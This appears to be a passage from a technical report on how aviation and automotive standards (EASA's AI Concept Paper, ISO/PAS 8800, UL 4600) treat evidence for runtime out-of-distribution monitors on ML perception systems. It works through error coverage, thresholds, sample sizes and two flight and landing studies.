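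EASA's presentation slides from November 2025 show that the proposal keeps some of the old ethics objectives and moves the content of others to human factors or explainability, so an Issue 2 code may no longer refer to the same requirement. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology. That would fit a general requirement to detect inputs outside the ODD better than a requirement to use a particular OOD method. For a monitor's credit, the most important points to check are whether the proposal keeps the exclusion of levels A and B and the ban on reductions within a constituent. If EASA relaxed either, a monitor could receive more credit than it can under Issue 2.

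The consultation was due to end in February 2026, after three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that the second proposal, with requirements for individual areas of aviation, was still to come. Until that proposal appears, Issue 2 remains the practical reference for a runway detector at Level 1 or 2.

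EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. At Level 1, a monitor's flag on the runway detector can trigger a warning, and the pilot can look out of the window. An aircraft with nobody on board must react automatically, so the quality of the backup matters at least as much as the quality of the flag.

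At the other end of the scale, EASA now also describes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with the user or any link to decisions. A learned monitor that only collects unusual runway images for engineers might fit this description. If someone used its flags to decide whether to continue an approach, it would no longer be Level 0 and could, for the first time, be considered for safety credit.

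The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to Issue 1 of EASA's Concept Paper, an earlier version published in December 2021 that covers only Level 1 applications. A special condition adds requirements where the ordinary certification rules do not adequately cover a new technology, and the UK CAA judged two paragraphs of the specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. It adopted EASA's division into trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation, so monitoring arguments written for EASA should be largely familiar to British assessors. However, those assessors may not accept a reference to Issue 2, so an applicant who wants approval from both authorities has to compare Issues 1 and 2 objective by objective.

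## What evidence assessors are told to expect

All three documents let an assessor ask a manufacturer to show that its runtime input monitor works, but none sets a minimum performance for it. They also set out more detailed testing expectations for the model than for the monitor. A manufacturer could therefore submit a long test report on unusual images without showing that the monitor flagged any of them.

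### Who assesses, and with what authority

For cars, Part 2 of ISO 26262 describes the checks. In a confirmation review, someone other than the author examines whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, satisfies the standard. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the function as a whole achieves functional safety and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may work for the same company. ISO 26262 is voluntary, so the assessor's authority comes from the manufacturer's procedures and contracts.

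A functional safety assessment covers malfunctions, so it can leave out the monitor's error coverage. None of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins restates specifies an assessor for error coverage. A manufacturer that claims credit for it should therefore include it explicitly in the assessor's assignment.

UL 4600 combines the developer's self-assessment with an audit by an independent assessor. The assessor may be an employee, but Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that he encourages companies to use an outside firm such as TÜV. Conformance earns no special certificate, and a company might not announce it. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements but does not disclose the safety case. These accounts date from 2020 and 2021. In the second edition,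 in 2022, UL revised the requirements on external and independent assessment and replaced the term "self-audit" with "self-assessment", so a manufacturer should check the current text.

EASA has far more power, because manufacturers need regulatory approval for an aircraft design. It can apply expectations from the Concept Paper to a certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document that addresses a particular issue in that project. EASA doesn't guarantee that following the paper will lead to approval. After approval, manufacturers must investigate in-service data and report potentially unsafe conditions, and EASA can issue an airworthiness directive that makes a correction mandatory. Objective QA-01 calls for quality and process assurance within the applicant's organisation, with the required level of independence.

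### A specification of what the monitor must catch

The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle begins with a safety assurance argument and safety requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. An assessor can therefore expect the manufacturer to have defined the monitor's role before testing it. The documents Hawkins lists for this phase include a record of the AI system's known insufficiencies, such as the pedestrian detector's trouble with half-hidden people. Hawkins also restates a requirement to identify safety requirements that support the measures for ensuring safety during operation. The assessor can then check that every insufficiency assigned to the monitor has a requirement and that every requirement has a test.

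This comparison works only for insufficiencies the team has found. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) explains that verification concentrates on known unsafe scenarios and validation on unknown unsafe ones. Manufacturers often want an OOD monitor for the unknown unsafe scenarios, which no specification can list. The team can still specify broad categories, such as people with unusual outlines, and have outsiders choose the test scenes. An assessor should give less weight to results on scenes the monitor's designers chose, because they know what the monitor is good at.

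For the specification, EASA's MOC-SA-01-6 has the applicant establish a taxonomy of the AI/ML constituent's failures and evaluate possible failure modes together with the means of detecting them. The runway detector might report no runway, outline a taxiway instead, shift the outline by 25 metres or repeat an old result. An applicant who lists an OOD monitor as the means of detecting the taxiway error in clear weather is overclaiming, because the image is ordinary. An assessor can find this kind of overclaiming before looking at any test results.

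In a UL 4600 safety case, the wording of the claim about the monitor serves as the specification. UL's scope statement describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so an assessor has grounds to object that the claim leaves out people carrying large loads, even if the standard's prompts don't include them.

### Justification of the threshold

The assessor needs to know how the team chose the monitor's threshold τ. Suppose at one setting the monitor flags 93 per cent of recorded misses and one ordinary frame in 200. At a higher setting, it flags 85 per cent of misses and one ordinary frame in 2,000. At 30 frames a second, the first setting produces a false flag about every seven seconds and the second about every 67 seconds. The first might be acceptable if the car slows down only after several flags in a row, but hardly acceptable if it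 brakes for each one.

Hawkins restates a requirement for pass/fail criteria for each test case of an AI component, so the team has to decide in advance what counts as a successful flag. For the man with the mattress, the criterion might be a flag within five frames of his coming into view. The result is trustworthy only if the team fixed τ before running the test, because adjusting τ afterwards until the monitor passes makes the test part of the tuning. In Hawkins' example, the developers choose among candidate models by weighing missed signs against false detections, and record their reasons in a development log. A similar log entry for τ, including the alternatives the team rejected, would give an assessor most of what they need.

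Two other kinds of threshold can be mistaken for evidence about the monitor's threshold τ. EASA's Objective SA-03 calls on the applicant to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to guarantee that design assumptions hold in service, and a safety performance indicator under UL 4600 also has a threshold. Both apply to data collected from operation, for example a limit of 5 per cent on the share of approaches with low sun. An applicant could justify that limit without explaining why the monitor flags an image at a distance of 20 rather than 30.

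### OOD and edge-case test data

Testing a model on unfamiliar images doesn't show how well a monitor detects them. Suppose the runway team collects 1,000 images of snow-covered runways. The model finds the runway in 700 and puts it in the wrong place in 300. This measures the model's robustness, and a robustness report could end there. The monitor flags 600 of the 1,000 images, a detection rate of 60 per cent. Those 600 might include all 300 of the model's errors or only 150, so the monitor's error coverage could be 100 per cent or 50 per cent. To find out, the team has to run the model and the monitor on the same images and compare their results image by image.

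EASA's Objective IMP-10 covers the first of these tests. The applicant should verify that the inference model, the version of the trained model that runs on the aircraft, is robust in adverse conditions. The test cases should include edge or corner cases within the ODD, such as snow and fog, as well as OOD cases. In the example, the result would be the 700 correct images out of 1,000. Objective IMP-09 covers the model's stability under ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise. Good results on IMP-10 reduce the need for a monitor and poor results show where one might help, but neither shows that the monitor detects anything.

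A learned monitor is an exception because it contains its own inference model. If the applicant treats an autoencoder as an AI/ML constituent, IMP-10 applies to it too, and it is robust if it gives useful scores under adverse conditions. For other monitors, evidence of detection comes under more general objectives. Under DA-10, the applicant verifies each requirement of the AI/ML constituent, and under IMP-11, the applicant tests the integrated constituent against its requirements. An assessor should read those requirements before the test report, because they determine what the applicant has to show. If a requirement is to flag 90 per cent of images taken in visibility below five kilometres, the applicant has to test that, but if it is only that the system has an input monitor, the applicant could pass by showing that the monitor is running.

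When the safety assessment has to be quantitative, MOC-SA-01-7 adds that performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of the constituent's failure modes. Suppose the monitor misses 14 of 200 wrong runway positions, or 7 per cent. A one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit raises the estimate to about 11 per cent, and a 99 per cent limit to about 12 per cent. EASA does not state which level is conservative enough. It also acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. MOC-SA-01-7 applies to the monitor only if a missed flag is one of the listed failure modes. If the applicant omits it, the assessment could contain no figure for the monitor.

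Under ISO/PAS 8800, test cases have to verify the AI component's safety requirements adequately "within the specified input space of the AI system", in Hawkins' wording. This is a problem for a monitor that should detect when the car has left its ODD. If the specified input space ends at a visibility of 150 metres, it excludes tests in thicker fog, where the monitor has to work. The team can avoid the problem by specifying a wider input space for the monitor than for the detector. Hawkins also mentions deriving test cases from boundary values and by error guessing, in which testers use their experience to think of likely mistakes. Boundary values suit a range check, with tests at 149 and 151 metres, and error guessing could produce the case of the man with the mattress.

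ISO/PAS 8800 also requires tests of components that can run alone and of the integrated AI system. The integrated tests are the natural place to measure error coverage. Assessors who ask for this measurement can most directly cite the requirement to argue that the chosen combination of measures is effective, because a team that includes the monitor in that combination has to explain what the monitor adds.

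The voting draft of UL 4600 did not prescribe how to measure the detector's false negative and false positive rates, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. ANSI describes the first edition as setting criteria for assessing the safety case without mandating an overall design process. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the standard's prompt 5.4.3.2 requires safety performance indicators where aspects of the product are difficult to reproduce. Dangerous misses in ordinary traffic are a good example, since the team cannot stage them realistically without knowing what causes them.

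| Provision | Model's robustness to unusual inputs | Monitor's detection of them |
|---|---|---|
| EASA IMP-09: ordinary fluctuations in the input | Yes, for small disturbances | No |
| EASA IMP-10: adverse conditions, including OOD test cases | Yes | Only if the monitor is itself a learned model |
| EASA DA-10 and IMP-11: requirements of the constituent | If a requirement covers it | If a requirement covers it |
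| EASA MOC-SA-01-7: probability of failure modes | Yes, through the rate of wrong outputs | If a missed flag is a listed failure mode |
| EASA SA-02 and SA-03: data and metrics in service | Indirectly, through performance trends | If the applicant chooses a metric for it |
| ISO/PAS 8800: test cases for AI components | If a requirement covers it | If a requirement covers it |
| ISO/PAS 8800: argument that the measures are effective | Yes, where robustness training is a measure | Yes, where the monitor is a measure |
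| UL 4600 voting draft, 8.4.1: perception performance | Partly, through the detector's error rates | Permitted but not required |
| UL 4600 section 16: safety performance indicators | If a claim concerns it | If a claim concerns it |

### Independence from the model

Test results also provide the best evidence of independence. If a detector misses the pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the monitor fails to flag 5 per cent of difficult scenes overall, independent failures would leave about five of the 100 misses unflagged. If the team finds 40 unflagged misses, the two components share a weakness, whatever the architecture diagram shows. EASA includes this kind of check in verification under MOC-SA-01-9, so the applicant has to show that the finished system meets its independence requirements. For a car, the same comparison could test the independence claimed in an ASIL decomposition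 or a UL 4600 safety case.

The people who prepare the evidence should also be independent. Having a separate group prepare the verification images, as in Hawkins' example, helps with choices the developers made out of habit, such as always photographing mattresses from the side. It does not make the monitor technically independent of the detector, because the two networks can still fail on the same images. Technical independence also doesn't require separate teams, since a single team can build two channels that rarely fail together.

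### Behaviour on the target hardware

A monitor can change its behaviour when engineers move it from a development computer to the vehicle. They often round a network's numbers to fewer digits so that it runs faster. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the training images, and the converted network rounds it to steps of 0.1. Rounding can then move the feature by 0.05, which adds

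0.05² / 0.02² = 6.25

to the squared distance of an image that was exactly average on that feature. The detector may still draw the same boxes, while the monitor suddenly flags ordinary streets. If the engineers then raise τ to stop the false alarms, the coverage measured at the old setting no longer applies.

A monitor can also be too slow. At 30 frames a second, the computer has 33 milliseconds for each frame. An ensemble of ten networks that take five milliseconds each needs 50 milliseconds if they run one after another, so the monitor would have to skip frames or use more hardware. If it skips frames, coverage measured offline on every frame would overstate its coverage in operation.

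ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to identify differences between the development and target environments, evaluate their effect on the safety requirements and take measures where necessary. Under EASA's more detailed guidance, the applicant verifies that converting or optimising the model has not harmed the properties it should keep (IMP-06). The applicant also assesses software and hardware differences, such as different mathematical libraries, unless it verifies all the model's properties on the target platform (IMP-07). EASA expects tests on that platform and further tests in the subsystem with representative interfaces to the sensors (IMP-11). IMP-06 and IMP-07 concern the model, but an assessor should also ask for a feature-distance monitor's scores before and after conversion, because the monitor depends heavily on the model's internal values.

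### Records from operation

UL 4600 has the most developed requirements for measuring safety performance, with a whole section on metrics and safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI compares a metric with a threshold and links the result to a claim in the safety case. For example, a safety case might claim that the monitor flags at least 93 per cent of dangerous misses in time. The SPI could then be the share of misses flagged each month, counting only those revealed by a comparison with laser data. If that share falls to 80 per cent, the SPI is violated and the manufacturer has to treat the claim as false. If the share stays at or above 93 per cent, the claim may still be false, because the comparison may not reveal every miss.

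Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading indicators, which point to a problem before a serious loss. Unexpected activations of a fail-safe are one leading indicator. The share of misses that the monitor flags could be another, because the team can measure it from misses that hurt nobody. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later outcomes. If the share of flagged misses appears steady while collisions increase, the manufacturer should question how it measures that share.

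Each SPI record must also be tied to an identified version of the product. After retraining the detector, a manufacturer cannot assume that the monitor's old coverage still holds, because the new detector makes different errors and may produce different features. UL 4600 therefore requires manufacturers to consider updating SPIs when they analyse the safety impact of a software update. An assessor who finds two years of good SPI data should ask how much of it comes from the software now on the road.

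SPIs can also test assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests attaching them to assumptions about how often situations occur, partly to find edge cases that the original argument missed. If the driverless car's safety case assumes that people carry large loads across its path once in 50,000 encounters, and the fleet records one in 5,000, the manufacturer has to revise the argument even if no accident has happened.

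A larger fleet leaves less time to respond. If an undetected weakness in the monitor causes one additional dangerous miss per million encounters, and each car has 200 encounters a day, a fleet of 100 cars would have such a miss about every 50 days and a fleet of 5,000 about every day. Ratiu and colleagues list lower speeds, geofencing and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet among the possible responses. They also suggest "meta-SPIs" to test whether the SPIs are adequate. One of these detects a loss that occurs while every SPI lower in the argument is within its limit, which would show that the manufacturer had been measuring the wrong things.

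EASA sets similar objectives for aircraft. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies the data needed to detect potential problems in service and check design assumptions, including those about the ODD. The applicant must also protect the integrity of this data. Under SA-03, the applicant sets the values and evaluation periods for judging the data. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with in-service data as one way to detect a loss of safety margin. For the runway detector, this could mean replacing the assumed rate of exits from the ODD with the rate observed in the first year.

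Objective EXP-09 concerns the means of recording. The records should be enough to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour and to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. They are used for the operator's safety management, the applicant's continuing assessment and accident investigation. Only accident investigation requires a crash-protected recorder on an aircraft.

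*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describe how the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle for cars also continues into operation. According to Hawkins, the manufacturer must revise the safety requirements where necessary and account for insufficiencies observed after deployment when it manages its data sets. An assessor could therefore trace a missed pedestrian from the field report to the revised requirement and the new training images. None of these accounts mentions an equivalent to UL 4600's rule against relying on lagging indicators alone.

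Under any of the documents, records of the monitor's flags alone cannot show what it misses. If the monitor fails to flag a pedestrian in a grey coat, a car that stores only flagged frames will have no record of her unless there is an accident. *Taming Silent Failures* describes an audit log that links safety goals to the monitor's runtime verdicts, but this log alone cannot show when a verdict is wrong. The manufacturer also needs to keep a sample of unflagged frames and compare them with another source, such as laser data for pedestrians or satellite positions for runways. An assessor should ask for this sample before treating a low number of flags as a good sign.

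### No minimum detection rate, confidence level or sample size

The ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins restates set no minimum detection rate for a monitor, no confidence level and no number of test images. The figures he gives, 95 per cent of frames and an mAP of 0.90, come from the stop-sign example. The requirements call for "sufficient" measures and tests that "adequately" verify, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as "strictly non-prescriptive regarding implementation mechanisms". UL 4600 sets no such limits either, as UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms. EASA's objectives on safety assessment, verification and monitoring leave the applicant to define the values.

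The assessor therefore has to work back from a target for the whole function. Under ISO/PAS 8800, that target is the safety requirement the vehicle-level team allocates. Under UL 4600, it is the acceptable risk the manufacturer defines in the safety case. The target is firmer in aviation because the applicant sets safety objectives according to how severe a failure would be. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance on system safety associates a hazardous failure condition with an average probability of no more than one in ten million per flight hour. An assessor can then calculate how much of the risk reduction depends on the monitor and judge whether the evidence supports that share.

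There is a good case for not prescribing a minimum detection rate. The driverless car in the UL 4600 example needs an error coverage of about 93 per cent because its detector alone makes ten dangerous misses per million encounters. For a car whose detector makes only two, about 52 per cent would meet the same target. A universal minimum of 90 per cent would be too low for the first car and unnecessarily high for the second, where it might cause many needless stops. A fixed rate would also encourage manufacturers to test with images that are easy to recognise as unusual. The technology is also still changing quickly. EASA expects research projects and in-service experience to improve its means of compliance, and UL chose flexibility in 2020 partly because the industry had not settled on a testing method.

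The objection is that an assessor may have nothing to compare the manufacturer's coverage figure with. Koopman and Widen see latitude in UL 4600's definition of "safe", and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports a lack of vehicle-level error rates for Level 3 systems. Either problem could let a manufacturer choose a coverage that its monitor already achieves and then write an argument that needs no more. The hardware coverage classes in ISO 26262 at least give assessors a common scale.

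The argument for flexibility is much weaker for the confidence level and the reporting of samples than for the detection rate. The detection rate a car needs depends on its detector and brakes, but the uncertainty in a result from 200 test cases does not. A standard could require every applicant to report the number of errors tested, where they came from, how many the monitor flagged, and a confidence limit at a fixed level, without prescribing a type of monitor or a minimum detection rate. Assessors could then compare two manufacturers' monitors on the same terms, and they could see that 14 staged scenes are weak evidence for a claimed detection rate of 93 per cent.

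## Measuring a monitor and turning the result into a safety claim

A runtime input monitor can detect 95 per cent of unusual images and still miss more than half of the model errors that endanger people. A safety claim therefore needs to state what share of these errors the monitor misses, how many errors the team tested, and how the team collected them.

### Counting unusual inputs

Researchers usually test an OOD monitor on a mixture of ordinary and unusual images. The detection rate is the share of the unusual images that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of the ordinary images that it flags. If the driverless car's monitor flags 950 of 1,000 unusual street scenes and 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones, its detection rate is 95 per cent and its false alarm rate is 5 per cent. Both rates depend on the threshold τ, so neither is very informative without the other. For example,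 if τ is set so that the monitor flags every image, the detection rate is 100 per cent, but so is the false alarm rate.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold τ varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three unusual images score 5, 9 and 12 and four ordinary images score 2, 3, 4 and 6, the unusual image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

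A monitor in a car runs at one threshold, so it can have a good AUROC and still be useless. Suppose monitor A scores 90 per cent of unusual images above every ordinary image and the other 10 per cent below every ordinary image. Monitor B scores all unusual images above 90 per cent of the ordinary ones but below the remaining 10 per cent. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the car can tolerate false alarms on only 1 per cent of ordinary images, monitor A detects 90 per cent of unusual images and monitor B detects none.

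Hodge and colleagues recommend requirements that state the detection and false alarm rates together, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. For safety-critical uses, they consider missing few OOD inputs more important than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

Engineers should also measure the false alarm rate on new data. If they set τ so that 5 per cent of their calibration images exceed it, 8 per cent of images from other streets may exceed it. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots in simulation, uses the false alarm rate measured on held-out data instead of the nominal target.

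### Counting the model's errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that OOD detection is only a stand-in for a monitor's real task, which is to reject wrong predictions. The paper also shows how hard it is to say where OOD begins. Its network correctly classified 93.7 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent at twice the original brightness, 55.2 per cent at three times and 37.9 per cent at four times, with no clear point at which the images became OOD.

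Suppose a team defines images at double brightness as OOD and tests a monitor on 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened copies. The monitor flags every copy and none of the originals, giving a detection rate of 100 per cent, no false alarms and an AUROC of 1. The network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the copies, so the monitor catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76 per cent. The other 804 of its 1,000 flags are on images the network got right.

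Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 OOD data sets with two network designs. They concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that best detects errors. Error detection is easy to measure directly when the test images have labels, because the team only has to run the model on them. Guérin and colleagues also found that monitors work better if engineers remove the training images that the model gets wrong before building the monitor, so that it does not learn to accept them as normal.

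Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that later studies have adopted. In their simplest form, each is a share of all test images:

- safety gain (SG): the model is wrong and the monitor flags the image
- residual hazard (RH): the model is wrong and the monitor does not flag the image
- availability cost (AC): the model is right but the monitor flags the image

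Error coverage, the share of the model's errors that the monitor flags, follows from the first two:

c = SG / (SG + RH)

For the brightness monitor, SG is 0.098, RH is 0.0315 and AC is 0.402, which again gives a coverage of 76 per cent.

This simple version treats all errors alike, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than missing one on the crossing. In the full version, the safety gain is the difference between the safety of the rest of the trip with the monitor and without it. Guerin and colleagues compared the two versions in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Their monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when detection boxes changed implausibly between frames.

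Measured per image, the monitor flagged 76 per cent of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5 per cent of all images. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents and cut the car's availability by 80 per cent. Even a low false-alarm rate per image reduced availability this much because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In a test with a drone that had to make an emergency landing, the monitor could reject a safe landing zone when no other was available, and the drone would then open its parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues judged each candidate zone separately, but only about a third when they judged where the drone would land.

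### From a 95 per cent detection rate to 44 per cent error coverage

The figures in this example are illustrative. A pedestrian detector makes a hazardous error in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and 40 per cent of these errors occur on OOD inputs. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the errors on OOD inputs and 10 per cent of the rest. Its error coverage is

c = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44

or 44 per cent. The detector makes 10 hazardous errors per 100,000 encounters, of which 5.6 go undetected. A manufacturer that mistook the 95 per cent for the error coverage would claim a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 11.

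A better OOD detector would add little coverage, because most errors occur on inputs that look ordinary. Even if the monitor flagged every error on an OOD input, coverage would rise only to 46 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the monitor would also have to flag 83 per cent of the errors on ordinary-looking inputs.

The monitor may be flagging 10 per cent of these errors by chance. If it also flags 10 per cent of ordinary encounters in which the detector is right, it does no better than flagging encounters at random, and the car would react needlessly around 10,000 times per 100,000 encounters to catch 4.4 errors. An assessor should therefore compare how often the monitor flags wrong outputs with how often it flags correct ones.

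Flags that come too late to act on do not count towards coverage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a required response and a deadline for each condition that a monitor checks. *RESCUE* counts an alarm as useful only if an effective intervention is still available and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If a quarter of the flags in the example came too late for the car to brake, coverage would fall to 33 per cent and 6.7 errors per 100,000 would remain.

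### How many hazardous cases a claim needs

A team has to estimate coverage from a sample of hazardous errors. Suppose it tests n independent cases and the monitor flags them all. If the true coverage were c, the probability of this perfect result would be cⁿ. The team can claim a coverage of at least c with 95 per cent confidence when that probability is no more than 5 per cent:

cⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

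The inequality changes direction because ln c is negative. For a coverage of 90 per cent, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so the team needs 29 cases. The table also shows how many cases the team needs if the monitor misses one, and how long collecting the smaller number of cases on the road would take. The collection times are based on an assumed rate of one hazardous error per 10,000 encounters and an assumed fleet of 100 cars with 200 encounters each per day.

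| Coverage claimed | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss | Encounters needed for the no-miss test | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 per cent | 29 | 46 | 290,000 | 15 days |
| At least 99 per cent | 299 | 473 | 2.99 million | 150 days |
| At least 99.9 per cent | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 29.95 million | 4.1 years |

A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no misses. A monitor with a true coverage of 95 per cent flags all 29 cases only 23 per cent of the time. Collecting another 29 cases and trying again after a failure undermines the stated confidence, because a monitor with a true coverage of 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one test but a 13 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The team should therefore set the number of cases and permitted misses in advance, and report every attempt.

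The formula assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of the hazardous errors that occur in operation. If the team in the example tested 299 errors on OOD inputs and the monitor flagged them all, the team could claim at least 99 per cent coverage of such errors. The monitor's coverage of all errors could still be as low as 46 per cent.

The formula also assumes a fixed monitor and a fixed detector, so engineers cannot change τ or retrain the network during the test. Video frames are easy to mistake for independent cases. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 29 frames of the man with the mattress in less than a second, but those frames are one case. A team that counted them separately could claim 90 per cent coverage from a single encounter.

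A team with few errors from the road could test the OOD and ordinary-looking groups separately and combine the results, but it would still need road data to establish the size of each group. If 24 of 60 errors recorded on the road involved OOD inputs, the true share could plausibly be from 28 to 52 per cent. Coverage could then be from 34 to 54 per cent, even if the monitor's rates of 95 and 10 per cent for the two groups, respectively, were exact.

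### Why error coverage is not diagnostic coverage

A safety engineer may want to enter the 44 per cent in the car's hardware calculation as diagnostic coverage, the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. For a camera processor with 100 failures per billion hours, the calculation would then count only 56 as undetected, although the team never tested the monitor on failing processors. The calculation would also leave out the detector's one error per 10,000 encounters.

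Error coverage also changes with the mix of errors on the road, so improving the detector can lower it. Suppose engineers retrain the detector on unusual images and cut its errors on OOD inputs from four to one per 100,000 encounters. The monitor's coverage drops from 44 to 22 per cent because most of the errors it was good at catching are gone. The car is still slightly safer, because undetected errors fall from 5.6 to 5.45 per 100,000 encounters. A manufacturer should therefore report error coverage separately from the hardware figures and state which detector, ODD and test sample it applies to.

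### The DLR flight test

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flight-tested an ODD monitor with a system that could one day stop an air taxi from landing on people. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that detects people in images from a downward-facing camera. The ODD monitor checks that the aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flies no faster than 10 metres a second, keeps the camera angle within 10 degrees and stays inside a permitted area. A second monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in each image.

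In October 2022, the team made twelve flights over an airfield with a six-rotor drone, using mannequins in place of people. Six flights went outside the ODD limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team randomly selected 587 of the 6,993 recorded images and labelled the 684 objects in them. The detector found 51 per cent of the objects overall and 87 per cent of those in images taken inside the ODD. Precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 74 per cent overall and 96 per cent inside the ODD.

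These results show that the limits separated good conditions from bad ones for this detector, but they do not give a representative error coverage, because coverage depends largely on the flight plan. The detector missed about 335 of the 684 objects. If 300 of the objects had been in images inside the ODD, about 39 of the misses would have occurred there, and the monitor would have flagged the other 296, a coverage of 88 per cent. But if the team had stayed inside the ODD on all twelve flights, the same monitor would have flagged none of the misses.

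On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 in the comparison images, so a threshold between these values would separate the two sets completely. The other three image properties hardly changed. The result is encouraging evidence that the edge measure can detect one kind of blur, but the many images from that flight count as only one independent case.

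An assessor could use the flight test as evidence that a monitor can check ODD limits on a flying aircraft, and that staying within those limits improves this detector's performance. The test cannot support a claim that the monitor prevents accidents, because the team had not yet connected it to the autopilot. The team also left out the independent hardware that certification might require. The detector still missed 13 per cent of the objects inside the ODD, so an air taxi would need another safeguard for them.

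### The 2026 landing study

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring error coverage because it tests a runway detector and three monitors on the same labelled images. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within a permitted landing cone. The second flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The third compares the detector's internal features with those it produced for correct detections in training.

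The detector was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all inside the ODD. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true box. By this measure, it was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. The percentages in the table follow from the published safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

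| Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged (error coverage) | Correct outputs flagged (false alarm rate) | Accepted images that are still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but much of the reduction came from rejecting 41 per cent of all images. Among the images the system still accepted, the share of wrong outputs fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The landing cone and image properties monitors flagged wrong outputs hardly more often than correct ones, so on this test they did little better than random rejection. The internal features monitor was more selective.

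The sample is large for such tests. The detector was wrong on about 447 images, and the monitors flagged about 215 of them. If these were independent cases, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 44 per cent. But the test set averages 28 images per runway, and one worn marking could cause errors in many of them. If each of the 79 runways counted as only one case, the lower limit would be closer to 39 per cent.

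Dario and colleagues also tested the two image-based monitors on 15 sets of corrupted copies, covering five types of corruption at three levels of severity. The image properties monitor caught every error under strong noise only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it flagged 16 per cent of the wrong outputs and 22 per cent of the correct ones, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

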